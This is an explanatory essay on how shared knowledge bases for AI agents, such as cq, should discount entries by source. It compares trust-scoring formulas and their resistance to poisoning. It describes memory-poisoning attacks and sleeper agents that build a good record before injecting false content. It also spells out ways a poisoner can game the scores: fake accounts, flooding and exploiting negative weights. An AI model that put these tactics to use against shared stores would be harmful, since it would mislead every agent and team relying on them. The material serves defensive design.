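# Discounting entries by source in shared knowledge bases: trusting peers while resisting poisoning

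## Shared knowledge bases and the two ways of misjudging a contributor

A shared knowledge base is a store of claims that many parties write to and consult. An entry is a claim together with whatever the store records about its origin. The contributor, or source, is the person, organisation or AI agent that wrote the entry, and the reader is the person or agent that retrieves it and may act on it. Readers seldom know the contributor and often cannot repeat the work behind the claim, so they must judge for themselves how far to believe it. Confidence is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a reader assigns to an entry being true. A discount is a reduction in the weight a reader gives an entry because of its source. Readers who discount too little accept false and hostile entries, while those who discount too much lose what others have learned.

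Stack Overflow, a website founded in 2008 where strangers answer each other's technical questions, is a human example of a shared knowledge base, and programmers have long relied on it. Peter Wilson of Mozilla.ai, an AI company set up by the makers of Firefox, describes its decline in the post *cq* (2026). The site received more than 200,000 questions a month at its peak in 2014 and 3,862 in December 2025. The fall began around the launch of ChatGPT, one of the language models trained on the site's answers.

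AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks such as writing and testing code, now have shared knowledge bases of their own. Tencent launched a test version of one, Team Memory, in August 2026. Kerner (2026), in *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team*, reports that it gives all of a team's agents access to the same chat history, code and documents. Mozilla.ai has published the design of another, cq, in enough detail to follow an entry from start to finish.

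### One entry's path through cq

Wilson (2026), in *Shared Agent Knowledge Commons*, proposed three stores: a local one for each agent, one for each organisation, and a public commons. In the paper's example, when a program sends too many requests to the payments company Stripe, Stripe's servers reply with the status code 200, which normally means success, instead of the expected 429, and put the error message in the body of the reply. An agent that runs into this problem writes an entry with a summary, an explanation and a recommended action, which is to check the body for an error before treating the reply as a success. The entry goes straight into the agent's local store.

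An entry needs a nomination and a human decision to move up. In the example, a reviewer at the agent's own company approves the entry for the organisation's store five days after the first observation, and a reviewer for the commons approves it twelve days after that. The agent removes company-specific details before the second step. People without an organisation's store can nominate entries directly to the commons, subject to automatic filters and a community review. The original copy stays where it was, so a company keeps its entry even if the commons rejects it.

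Other agents then use the entry. An agent that finds it correct confirms it, which raises the entry's confidence, and an agent that finds it wrong or out of date flags it. By the end of February 2026, the example entry has 847 confirmations from 312 organisations and a confidence of 0.94. If 90 days pass without a new confirmation, the confidence starts to fall. These figures are illustrative, since Mozilla.ai only began building cq in March 2026. *Show HN*, the launch discussion on the forum Hacker News, includes a small real case. An agent running in Claude Code had recorded a warning that models remember outdated version numbers from their training data. An OpenAI model working in a different code repository later retrieved the warning, looked up the current versions on GitHub, and confirmed the entry.

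The count of organisations is separate from the count of confirmations because agents at the same company may well run the same software under the same instructions, in which case they will tend to make the same mistakes. Wilson suggests that three confirmations from three independent organisations might deserve more confidence than 800 from two, and Mozilla.ai's design document, *Architecture*, adopts this as a rule.

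Wilson concedes that a human reviewer can judge whether an entry looks correct, general and safe, but cannot reproduce the conditions in which the agent made its observation. A contributor's good record does not earn a lighter review. *Architecture* states, "Reputation does not reduce scrutiny," and the launch post has a similar motto, "Knowledge earns trust through use, not authority."

The software that Mozilla.ai has released is simpler than the proposal. Under version 0.3.1 of its *Schema*, the specification of cq's data formats, every new entry starts at a confidence of 0.5, whoever wrote it. Each confirmation adds 0.1 and each flag subtracts 0.15, within the limits of 0 and 1. Five confirmations therefore take an entry from a coin toss to certainty. The format has a field for the number of confirmations but none for the number of organisations, and its published scoring constants include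 no decay with time. A confirmation message contains the entry's identifier and nothing else, so an agent that checked the claim and an agent that merely repeated it add the same 0.1. (The example's 0.94 could not arise under these rules at all, because they move confidence in multiples of 0.05.)

The public commons has also stayed closed to outside contributors. *cq exchange* (2026) announced the hosted service that Mozilla.ai opened in spring 2026. Users get a private space for their own entries and can read a commons that only Mozilla.ai's staff fill. The documentation's *Introduction* lists community nominations and shared spaces for organisations as plans. For now cq admits no entries from strangers to its public store, so it avoids the hardest part of the problem, which is deciding what to do with them.

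### Four reasons to discount someone else's entry

The most common reason is probably honest error. In *The decision was mine, except I never made it*, Ward (2026) describes reading an agent's reasoning as it worked and seeing it note that "Phil" had decided on a certain approach. Philip Ward had made no such decision and wanted the opposite. An earlier agent had written the line into a document that later agents read, and the agent could not tell where it came from. This case is awkward for any scheme that discounts entries by source, because the record named the wrong person, and he was the one whose word the agent had most reason to follow.

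Even an entry that a careful, competent contributor got right can be false a year later because Stripe has changed its servers. The date of the last confirmation is then a much better guide to whether the entry still holds than the contributor's record, which is the argument for Wilson's 90-day rule. Many old confirmations may even mislead, since they show only that the claim used to be true.

An entry may also be true in the contributor's setting but false in the reader's. Wilson gives "Our Postgres needs 30s timeout, not default 5s" as an example of knowledge that belongs inside one organisation (Postgres is a database program, and the timeout is how long a program waits for an answer). Generalising an entry for the commons can make the problem worse, as another of Wilson's examples shows. Agents at a financial company learn that an internal service needs a timeout of 15 seconds during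 batch processing, although its documentation gives 5. To prepare the lesson for the commons, an agent removes the service's name, and the entry becomes a claim that internal services doing batch work may need three times the documented timeout. Twelve agents had confirmed the original claim about one service, but they had not tested the general one.

cq's search does take context into account, though loosely. In the *Schema*, overlap in subject tags makes up 55 percent of an entry's relevance score, and a match in programming language, framework and coding pattern adds 15 percent each. An entry from an entirely different technical setting can thus still score 0.55 out of 1. Wilson defends loose matching on the ground that a Stripe quirk first noted by a TypeScript programmer is just as useful to a Python programmer, which is true of that quirk and false of many others.

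Finally, the contributor may be hostile. Poisoning means deliberately adding false entries to a store so that readers believe or act on them. The motive may be commercial. Wilson worries about companies that would pay to push self-serving advice such as "Always use our API" into the commons, and would treat any financial penalty as a cost of advertising. Microsoft (2026) reported that its security researchers had found a growing trend of attacks that poison the memory of AI assistants for promotional purposes, possibly through "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Poisoning is more dangerous when the reader is an agent, because an agent may carry out what it reads. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Your agent's memory is a software supply chain* (2026) gives the example of a stored note to "always use the production database", the live one that customers depend on.

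Hostility differs from the other three reasons because it makes a contributor's past error rate a less reliable guide to the future rate. Honest mistakes occur more or less at random, so the past rate is a fair estimate for an honest contributor. A poisoner chooses which entry to falsify, and can build a good record beforehand by supplying many accurate entries, or confirm the false one from accounts under false identities. A hostile stranger can therefore produce the same evidence that would reassure a reader about an honest one.

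A single confidence number blends all four reasons. The *Schema* lets an agent flag an entry as stale, incorrect or a duplicate, but it has no code for an entry that is true elsewhere but not here, or for suspected manipulation. An agent can attach an explanation to its flag, but the server never passes that text on to later readers.

### Believing a false entry and ignoring a true one

A reader can make two kinds of mistake. One is false adoption, which means asserting a false entry as true and perhaps acting on it. The other is ignoring a true entry that would have helped.

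Sharing makes false adoption more harmful. As Kerner points out, a wrong fact in a common memory affects the whole team instead of inconveniencing one person. Ignoring true entries is also wasteful. Wilson estimates that the Stripe entry saves about 12,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes and its operator pays for) and four minutes of work each time an agent reads it before writing the code. That example is invented, but GitHub has measured a gain from shared memory in its Copilot coding tools. An agent that lacks a true entry may also guess instead of stopping to ask. Kerner cites a June 2026 survey in which 57 percent of enterprises had traced a confidently wrong answer from an agent back to missing or inconsistent context.

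The second error, disregarding a true entry, is harder to see. When a false entry breaks a program, someone may trace the fault to the entry. When an agent disregards a true entry, it works the answer out again, more slowly, and nobody complains. Operators who adjust their discounts in response to visible failures will therefore tend to set them too high.

How confident a reader should be before acting on an entry depends on how much time each error wastes, which varies from reader to reader. Suppose that acting on the Stripe entry saves 4 minutes if it is true and wastes 36 minutes if it is false. At a confidence of 0.94, the reader gains an average of 0.94 × 4 − 0.06 × 36 = 1.6 minutes and should act. At 0.8, the reader loses an average of 4 minutes. The break-even point is 36 / (36 + 4) = 0.9. It drops to 0.5 for a reader who can undo the mistake in 4 minutes and rises above 0.99 for one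 whose payment system would be down for ten hours.

This is the main argument for a graded discount over simply accepting or blocking entries. A store that blocks everything below 0.9 serves the first reader well, but it withholds useful entries from the second and lets through entries that the third should not act on. If the store passes on a graded confidence instead, each reader can apply their own threshold. A reader can also respond to a middling confidence by testing the entry. If a conclusive test takes one minute, the first reader, who would lose by acting on an untested entry at 0.8, comes out 2.2 minutes ahead by testing first. Entries from two contributors whom a reader half trusts may also together justify a step that neither would justify alone, whereas a block would discard both.

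A graded discount is only as good as the estimate of the contributor's reliability, which is the probability that their claim is right. The starting value of 0.5 in cq is a convention, not an estimate based on how often new entries turn out to be true.

### Probability, odds and log-odds

Combining evidence from several contributors is easier with odds than with probabilities. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, p / (1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 gives odds of 0.8 / 0.2, or 4 to 1. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds recovers the probability, in this case 4 / 5 = 0.8. The log-odds are the logarithm (here, natural) of the odds. They are zero for an even chance, positive for claims more likely true than false, and negative for claims more likely false than true.

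| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |
| 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

New evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a reader starts at even odds on a yes-or-no question, and a contributor gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, whichever answer is right. The contributor's "yes" is four times as probable if the true answer is yes (0.8 against 0.2), so it raises the reader's odds from 1 to 4 and their confidence from 0.5 to 0.8. If a second contributor of the same quality independently says yes, the odds rise to 16 and the confidence to 0.94. In log-odds the multiplication becomes addition, and each "yes" adds about 1.39, for a total of about 2.77.

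Two independent contributors of ordinary reliability are thus enough to reach 0.94, the figure Wilson's example gives for 847 confirmations. Either those confirmations are far from independent, or each is very weak evidence, or 0.94 is much too low.

On the same scale, cq's fixed step of 0.1 treats each confirmation as stronger evidence than the one before. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 multiplies the odds by 1.5, going from 0.8 to 0.9 multiplies them by 2.25, and going from 0.9 to 1 makes them infinite. This is odd because later confirmations come from agents that have already read the entry and its score, so they are, if anything, likely to be weaker evidence.

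## The arithmetic of a discount

Suppose a contributor records a claim with a confidence of 0.9, and a reader trusts that contributor at 0.6. Several formulas combine these numbers into the reader's confidence in the claim. Their results for this entry range from 0.54 to 0.74, and they differ greatly in how the result changes when a second or a tenth contributor agrees.

Part of the disagreement is over what the 0.6 measures. It may be the probability that the contributor is dependable, meaning that the reader would do well to adopt their figure unchanged. Or it may be their reliability, the probability that they are right, which differs because an undependable contributor can still be right by luck. On a yes-or-no question, someone who is dependable with probability 0.6 and otherwise guesses at random is right with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If a store publishes only a trust score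 of 0.6, readers cannot tell which probability it is.

### Multiplying trust by confidence

The simplest formula multiplies the two numbers to get 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. This is the probability that the contributor is dependable and the claim is true. It leaves out the chance that the contributor is undependable but the claim is still true, so doubt about the source makes the claim look almost as likely to be false as true. Taking the lower of the two numbers, 0.6, is a different rule, which caps trust instead of scaling it.

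The error grows as trust falls. At a trust of 0.3 the product is 0.27, so a reader who merely knows little about the contributor concludes that the claim is probably false. At a trust of zero the product is zero, so the reader concludes that anything the contributor asserts is certainly false. Relaying an entry also lowers the product. If the entry passes through two agents, each trusted at 0.6, the product drops to 0.32, though nobody has offered evidence against the claim.

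Multiplication does less harm in a search engine, where only the order of the results matters. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) multiplied each document's similarity to the query by a number for its type of source, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed papers down to 0.30 for AI-generated text. They tested this on 120 health documents, including ten crafted to mislead. Over ten queries with five results each, relevant documents rose from 24 of the 50 places to 36. Misleading documents fell only from 16 places to 14, and on two queries they gained a place. The misleading documents were also accurately labeled as low-trust source types, and a real poisoner would try to fake those labels. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) describes a system with an adjustable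 setting, between 0 and 1, that controls how far a source's reliability influences the ranking.

### Mixing toward a prior

If a contributor gives a claim 0.9, and therefore its negation 0.1, multiplying both by a trust of 0.6 gives 0.54 and 0.06, which add up to 0.60 instead of 1. The natural fix is to divide the missing 0.40 according to the prior, which is what the reader believed before seeing the entry. With trust t, stated confidence c and prior q, the reader's confidence becomes t × c + (1 − t) × q. At a prior of 0.5, this is 0.54 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. Lower trust now moves the reader's confidence toward the prior, and so does a longer chain of relays. If the claim passes through two agents, each trusted at 0.6, the reader's confidence is about 0.64.

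Mixing is vulnerable to poisoning because it replaces part of the prior with the contributor's figure, however strong the reader's grounds for the prior were. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 5 percent chance and a partly trusted contributor gives it 0.9. The reader moves to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.56. That is reasonable only if the contributor already took the claim's implausibility into account, which a poisoner has not done. The formula can also lower a reader's confidence in a claim even though the contributor agrees with them. With the same entry, a prior of 0.95 falls to 0.92.

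### Keeping the uncertainty separate

Glenn Shafer published his discounting method in 1976 as part of a theory of evidence that he developed from Arthur Dempster's work. The method assigns the missing 0.40 to "either", which represents ignorance, and leaves the reader with a belief of 0.54 that the claim is true and a disbelief of 0.06. *Deep evidential fusion with uncertainty quantification and contextual discounting* (2023) interprets the discount factor as the degree of belief that the source is reliable, and describes the result as a weaker, less informative version of what the source reported.

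Papers define the factor in opposite ways, so programmers need to check which definition a paper uses. *Analysis and Extension of the Evidential Reasoning Algorithm* (2019) defines it as the share of belief that the reader keeps, here 0.6, while *Conservative, Proportional and Optimistic Contextual Discounting in the Belief Functions Theory* (2013) defines it as the share that the reader removes, here 0.4.

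Jøsang's *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities* builds the same operation into subjective logic, where every opinion consists of belief, disbelief, uncertainty and a base rate, which is the probability of the claim in the absence of evidence. The reader's trust in the contributor is also an opinion of this kind. To discount an entry, the reader multiplies the contributor's belief and disbelief by their own belief in the contributor, and assigns the rest to uncertainty. The result is again (0.54, 0.06, 0.40). To get a single probability, the reader adds the base rate times the uncertainty to the belief: 0.54 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.74. For one entry, this is the same calculation as mixing toward a prior.

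The third number is still worth storing because it distinguishes ignorance from balanced evidence. A fully trusted contributor's report that a service fails half the time produces the opinion (0.5, 0.5, 0), while a complete stranger's report produces (0, 0, 1). Both convert to a probability of 0.5, but the reader is likely to learn much from asking someone else only if the report came from the stranger.

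Jøsang concedes that "there is no such thing as physical belief discounting" and that the operation can be interpreted in different ways. The choice of interpretation depends on what an untrustworthy contributor does. The standard rule assumes that they know nothing about the claim. Jøsang (2013), in *Subjective Logic*, a draft textbook, adds a rule for contributors who consistently assert the opposite of what they believe. If the reader assigns the remaining 0.4 to that possibility, their confidence in the entry is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment* (2013) considers a "naïve" rule that counts distrust of the contributor as disbelief in the claim. In the running example, this rule yields 0.54 for the claim and 0.46 against, the same result as plain multiplication. The paper objects that discounting should generally raise uncertainty, whereas this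 rule can lower it.

### Treating the entry as evidence

Another approach is to ignore the contributor's stated confidence of 0.9 and use the likelihood ratio of their claim. For a contributor of reliability r on a yes-or-no question, the ratio is r / (1 − r), so the claim adds ln(r / (1 − r)) to the log-odds. At r = 0.6, the odds rise by a factor of 1.5, the log-odds rise by 0.41, and an even prior becomes 0.6. The reader who started at 5 percent moves only to 7 percent, compared with 56 percent under mixing. Ignoring the stated confidence helps here because a poisoner can state any number.

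Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, showed that these log-odds are also the best voting weights for a group whose members share a goal but differ in ability. The group adds the weights of the yes votes, subtracts the weights of the no votes, and follows the sign of the total. A contributor with reliability 0.9 has a weight of 2.20, enough to outvote five contributors at 0.6 (2.03 together) but not six (2.43). With only two contributors, as *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) points out, the group always follows the more reliable one. The other contributor can only change how confident the reader is in the decision.

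Berend and Kontorovich (2013) set out the two assumptions behind this result in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*. The first is that yes and no are equally likely beforehand, which a reader can relax by adding the log-odds of the prior to the total. The second is independence, meaning that once the truth of the claim is fixed, one contributor's mistake must not make another's more likely. Berend and Kontorovich call only the second truly restrictive, and contributors who copy each other violate it.

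They also worked out how fast the group's error shrinks as members join. The probability of a wrong decision falls roughly exponentially with the sum of (r − 0.5) × ln(r / (1 − r)) over all members. This term is 0.88 for a contributor with r = 0.9 and 0.04 for one with r = 0.6, so by this measure one good contributor is worth about 22 mediocre ones. The ratio is far higher than the five or six for a single vote because mediocre contributors seldom all agree.

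*Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) notes that a contributor who is right half the time gets a weight of ln 1 = 0. They are as likely to say yes when the answer is no as when it is yes, so their answer gives the reader no information. This holds only for yes-or-no questions. If a timeout has twenty plausible values, a contributor who names the correct one half the time is very informative.

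A high success rate can be equally uninformative. In a store where 80 percent of entries are true, an agent that confirms everything it retrieves is right 80 percent of the time. The formula would give it a weight of 1.39, but its confirmations carry no information because it confirms false entries as readily as true ones. Haenni and Hartmann (2005), in *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources*, call such a source a yes-man. They propose recording separately how often each source confirms true claims and false ones. For the yes-man the two rates are equal, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Contextual discounting extends Shafer's method in a similar way, by letting a source's reliability depend on which answer is true. In a store built on confirmations, such as cq, this distinction probably matters more than fine-tuning the weights.

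### Negative weights

When a contributor's reliability is below 0.5, the weight turns negative, and *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) observes that this amounts to reversing the contributor's vote. Reversal is sound for a source that errs mechanically, such as a sensor with its wires crossed, because, as Haenni and Hartmann point out, a source that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right.

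A hostile contributor can exploit the reversal. A poisoner could give ten accounts a known reliability of 0.4 simply by posting falsehoods. If all ten then assert a true claim, the formula lowers the claim's probability from 0.5 to 0.02. Under this rule a terrible reputation gives a contributor as much influence as an excellent one, and it is much easier to acquire. Jøsang has a rule for contributors who assert the opposite of what they believe, and similarly cautions readers to apply it only where the situation makes such behavior plausible. The safe choice in an open store is to set negative weights to zero. This loses the information from honest sources that are consistently wrong, but those should be rare.

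### The volume problem

Because log-odds add, many weak entries together make strong evidence. Ten agreeing entries, each with a reliability of 0.6, multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times, for a total factor of about 58, which raises a prior of 0.5 to 0.98. Haenni and Hartmann trace the formula for unanimous witnesses back to Laplace and show that, for any reliability above 0.5, confidence approaches certainty as the number of agreeing witnesses grows.

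A fixed discount per entry therefore determines how many entries a poisoner needs, but doesn't limit their total influence. At a reliability of 0.6, a reader who acts at a confidence of 0.9 needs six agreeing entries, and one who waits for 0.99 needs twelve. Cutting the reliability of unknown accounts to 0.51, barely better than chance, raises these numbers to 55 and 115. A script can still open 115 accounts in an afternoon, and an honest newcomer at 0.51 has almost no influence.

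Honest contributors rarely produce such totals, because they disagree. If seven independent contributors, each with an accuracy of 0.6, vote on a claim, the majority is right 71 percent of the time. Seven accounts run by one poisoner always agree, and the formula gives their claim a confidence of 0.94. Ten independent contributors with the same accuracy of 0.6 would be unanimous on only about one claim in 163. A reader who often sees ten such contributors agree should suspect that they are either much more accurate than 0.6 or not independent.

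### A second and a tenth entry

The table gives the reader's confidence when every entry is like the first, with a stated confidence of 0.9, a trust of 0.6 and a prior of 0.5. In the last row, the 0.6 is reliability, and the stated confidence isn't used.

| Formula | One entry | Two | Ten | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing, one entry after another | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Shafer discounting, Dempster's rule | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.999 | 1 |
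| Subjective logic, cumulative fusion | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.875 | 0.90 |
| Subjective logic, averaging fusion | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Log-odds | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 1 |

Multiplying by a discount gives no rule for combining entries. Multiplying the discounted values together would lower the reader's confidence to 0.29 when two entries agree. In a ranking, each copy of an entry gets its own score, so ten copies can take ten places.

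Mixing entries one at a time uses each result as the prior for the next. The order then matters a great deal, because the latest entry always receives a weight of 0.6. A poisoner therefore only has to write last for their entry to outweigh all the earlier ones combined. If ten contributors put a claim at 0.9 and the poisoner then puts it at 0.1, the reader ends at 0.42.

Dempster's rule, usually paired with Shafer's discounting, multiplies the discounted opinions together, removes contradictions, and rescales what remains. Each entry multiplies the remaining ignorance by about 0.4, so the rule is as vulnerable to flooding as log-odds are.

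Cumulative fusion, which Jøsang originally called consensus, adds up observations instead. In subjective logic, an opinion corresponds to p observations for the claim and n against, where belief is p / (p + n + 2), disbelief is n / (p + n + 2) and uncertainty is 2 / (p + n + 2). The discounted entry is worth 2.7 observations for and 0.3 against. Ten such entries add up to 27 for and 3 against, which gives a confidence of (27 + 1) / (30 + 2) = 0.875. With more such entries, the reader becomes increasingly sure that the claim holds nine times out of ten. That makes sense for "this service times out under load", which can be true on some occasions and false on others, but much less for "version 4 removed this function", which is either true or not.

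The limit of 0.9 is only the confidence that the contributors chose to state, so it doesn't protect the reader against a flood of entries. If the contributors state complete certainty in all ten entries, cumulative fusion raises the reader's confidence to 0.97, and more entries can bring it arbitrarily close to 1.

Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone (2014), in *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty*, identified another flaw in subjective logic. Discounting two opinions and then combining them gives a different result from combining them and then discounting the result. A contributor can exploit this by splitting their evidence across several entries. Suppose they have seen the Stripe quirk 20 times and the reader trusts them at 0.6. If they report all 20 observations in one entry, the discounted entry counts as 2.4 observations and the reader's confidence is 0.77. If they split them into ten entries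 of two each, the discounted entries together count as 8.6 observations and the confidence rises to 0.91. Škorić and colleagues proposed scaling the observations themselves. With a factor of 0.6, the 20 observations count as 12 and the confidence is 0.93, however the contributor divides them up.

Averaging fusion is for contributors who watched the same events at the same time, so that a second report adds nothing to the first. It is the only method in the table in which agreement has no effect, so ten copies still give 0.74. A majority can still win, however. If ten hostile entries support a claim and one honest contributor of equal standing rejects it at 0.1, the average is 0.70.

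The right formula depends on who can write to the store and what kind of claims it holds. Multiplication suits a search index, as long as nobody reads the product as a probability. Mixing is adequate for a team's internal store, where most claims have a single entry and the members are known. Cumulative fusion, with the correction by Škorić and colleagues, suits measurements of how often something happens, if the contributors observed it separately. Log-odds are best for yes-or-no facts in a closed pool, such as a group of companies, where the members' records have been checked.

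A store that anyone can join needs a discount on each entry and a limit on the total contribution from unverified accounts. The limit is simple to add with log-odds. If it is 1.39, those accounts can together raise an even prior to at most 0.8, however many there are.

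## Scoring contributors whose past entries have been checked

Every formula for discounting an entry needs a number for the contributor's reliability, which the examples so far have assumed. If someone has checked the contributor's earlier entries, for instance by running the code or calling the service, a reader can estimate this number from how many were right and how many were wrong. The estimate is rough when few entries have been checked, and even a long record is a poor guide to a contributor who submitted correct entries in order to gain trust and then abuse it.

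### Estimating reliability from a short record

Suppose a contributor was right in 9 of 10 checked entries. The raw rate is 0.90, but someone who is right only 70 percent of the time would still get 9 or more out of 10 about 15 percent of the time. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposed a correction for online marketplaces such as eBay. The method describes an unknown reliability with a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 that narrows as results accumulate. If every reliability is equally plausible beforehand (a uniform prior), the mean of the curve after r right entries and s wrong ones is (r + 1) / (r + s + 2). For 9 out of 10, this is 10 / 12 = 0.83. The mean is also the probability that the contributor's next entry is right, provided that it resembles the ones already checked.

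The formula in effect adds two imaginary entries, one right and one wrong, to every record. This pulls the score for a short record strongly toward 0.5 and barely changes the score for a long one, an effect known as shrinkage. A store with enough data can use a better target than 0.5. If newcomers' entries prove true 70 percent of the time, it can add seven right and three wrong imaginary entries, which puts a newcomer at 0.70 and the contributor with 9 out of 10 at 16 / 20 = 0.80. The number of imaginary entries should be large if contributors are similarly accurate and small if their accuracy varies widely.

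A more cautious method asks how low the true rate could plausibly be. The statistician Edwin B. Wilson (not the Wilson of cq) published the formula in 1927. With a raw rate p from n checked entries, and z = 1.96 for a 95 percent interval, the lower bound is

(p + z²/2n − z × √((p(1 − p) + z²/4n) / n)) / (1 + z²/n).

For 9 out of 10 this is (1.092 − 0.267) / 1.384 = 0.60. *How Not To Sort By Average Rating* (Miller, 2009) recommends the bound to website programmers and reports that Reddit, Yelp and Digg adopted it. Miller objects that raw averages rank an item with 2 positive ratings out of 2 above one with 100 out of 101. The Wilson bound gives the first item 0.34 and the second 0.95.

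| Checked record | Raw rate | Beta mean | Wilson lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 90 of 100 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 900 of 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

In the log-odds formula, the contributor with 9 out of 10 gets a voting weight of 2.20 from the raw rate, 1.61 from the Beta mean and 0.39 from the Wilson bound. The raw rate is the worst choice, since a newcomer with 2 out of 2 would get infinite weight and outvote everyone. The Beta mean is the right input for combining evidence, because it is a probability. The Wilson bound is deliberately pessimistic, so it gives honest newcomers too little weight in a vote, but it suits decisions about privileges, such as who may publish without review. Miller (2012) later returned to the ranking problem in *Bayesian Average Ratings* with a Bayesian method, which he considered more flexible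 than the bound.

### Newcomers, old records and separate subjects

A newcomer has no record, so the starting score is a policy decision. If it is higher than the score of a contributor with a bad record, that contributor can gain by opening a new account. Jøsang and Ismail noted this problem and set it aside by assuming that nobody can change identity. A starting score near zero removes the incentive but gives honest newcomers' entries almost no weight.

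Contributors change, so old results should count for less. Jøsang and Ismail multiply the existing counts by a forgetting factor whenever a new result arrives. With a factor of 0.9, 25 right entries in a row count as only 9.3, and seven wrong ones then bring the mean below 0.5, compared with 26 without forgetting. Forgetting also caps the score. At 0.9 the counts can never add up to more than 10, so no contributor can score above 11 / 12 = 0.92, however long they have been right. This cap is useful in an open store because it limits how much influence a poisoner can accumulate. However, old results are discounted only when new ones arrive, so a dormant account keeps its score indefinitely, and someone who steals the account gets the score with it.

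A contributor may be excellent on databases but poor on payments, which is a reason to score each subject separately. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, examined the published results of 14 AI agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps. Different agents were best with the phone, payment and music apps. The best single agent averaged 0.743, and sending each task to the best agent for its app would have raised the average to 0.784. The gain was modest because the agents were fairly similar and each had about 24 results per app. In their simulations, separate scores that borrowed some evidence from related subjects helped most when the agents differed widely and had few results per subject.

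Borrowing evidence from related apps can give an agent a perfect score for tasks it cannot do. In Xia and Wang's formula, an agent's score for one app is a weighted average of all its results, with those from related apps counting for a tenth as much. If an attacker has one perfect result in the note-taking app and no results in the phone app, the average contains only that one result, so the small weight cancels out and the attacker scores 1.0 for phone tasks. The system then sent phone tasks to an agent that could not do them, and its loss relative to the best agent rose from 0 to 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 1. Xia and Wang brought the loss back to 0 by refusing to borrow for any agent without a direct result in the app being scored, although an attacker can still get around this rule with some effort. Shrinkage would also help, because with the two imaginary entries of the Beta formula, one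 borrowed success at a weight of 0.1 raises the score only from 0.50 to 0.52.

### Two hand-set update rules

Some memory systems for AI agents add or subtract fixed amounts of trust instead of counting. *SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a memory that several agents share on one user's computer. Every agent starts with a trust of 1.0. Good signals, such as consistent writes, add 0.01 to 0.02, and bad ones, such as flagged content, subtract 0.02 to 0.03. The system divides each change by 1 + 0.01n, where n is the number of signals the agent has received so far. An agent whose trust falls below 0.3 can no longer write or delete.

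This rule blocks a new agent after 27 flagged entries in a row. If trust cannot exceed 1.0, good behavior adds nothing to the score, but it still raises n, which makes later penalties smaller. After 100 good signals it takes 53 flags to block the agent, and after 1,000 it takes about 290. A poisoner who first builds a good record can therefore write more flagged entries before being blocked than a new agent can.

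Bhardwaj tested a "sleeper" agent, which behaves normally for 100 operations and then injects contradictory content, but used a different rule from the one that starts trust at 1.0. Each agent started at 0.667, and trust was the mean of a beta distribution. The sleeper's trust fell from 0.902 to 0.249, below the blocking threshold. Plain counting would have left an agent with 100 good and 100 bad operations at 102 / 203 = 0.50, so the test must have weighted bad operations more heavily than good ones. The result also depends on the system recognizing the bad operations as bad. It is unknown how the rule that starts at 1.0 would affect the same agent's trust.

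*MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) attaches a trust score to each stored memory. When a task succeeds, every memory the agents used gains 0.03, and when it fails, every one loses 0.05. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that this assigns credit crudely, since a success does not show that each memory helped.

The steps also determine where the score ends up. A memory gains trust on average only if more than 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.03) = 62.5 percent of its tasks succeed. Over a long run, a memory whose tasks succeed 65 percent of the time drifts toward 1, and one at 60 percent drifts toward 0. A score of 0.8 therefore does not mean that the memory is right 80 percent of the time. When tasks are hard, even an accurate memory can lose trust. On LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories, agents running Google's Gemma model and protected by MAPLE-Guard succeeded on only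 33 percent of tasks without any attack. At that rate, the steps alone would lower a perfectly accurate memory's trust by about 0.02 per task, although the guard also recalculates trust from other information.

Neither set of constants is calibrated. Xiong and colleagues say they set theirs by hand and do not claim that the numbers are optimal or robust. Bhardwaj makes penalties larger than rewards so that trust is harder to gain than to lose, but does not derive the size of either.

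An uncalibrated score can still serve as a warning. In an AppWorld test with Gemma, agents under attack succeeded on 88.4 percent of tasks with the complete MAPLE-Guard, but on 67.7 percent when it had no feedback on whether answers were correct. Removing that feedback also raised the share of honest agents' answers that failed after retrieving a poisoned memory from 0.1 to 16.3 percent. But the feedback came from the benchmark's answer key, which a working system would not have.

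Larger penalties than rewards make sense if the designer picks the ratio deliberately. To suit the Stripe reader with a threshold of 0.9, a score should rise only for contributors who are right more than 90 percent of the time. That takes penalties nine times as large as rewards, far from MAPLE-Guard's ratio of five to three. Usually, a better design gives correct and incorrect entries equal weight when estimating reliability and lets each reader's threshold account for the consequences of a mistake. The exception is a proven deliberate falsehood, which should lower the score much more than an honest mistake because it is much stronger evidence about the contributor's future entries.

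### Testing whether the scores mean what they say

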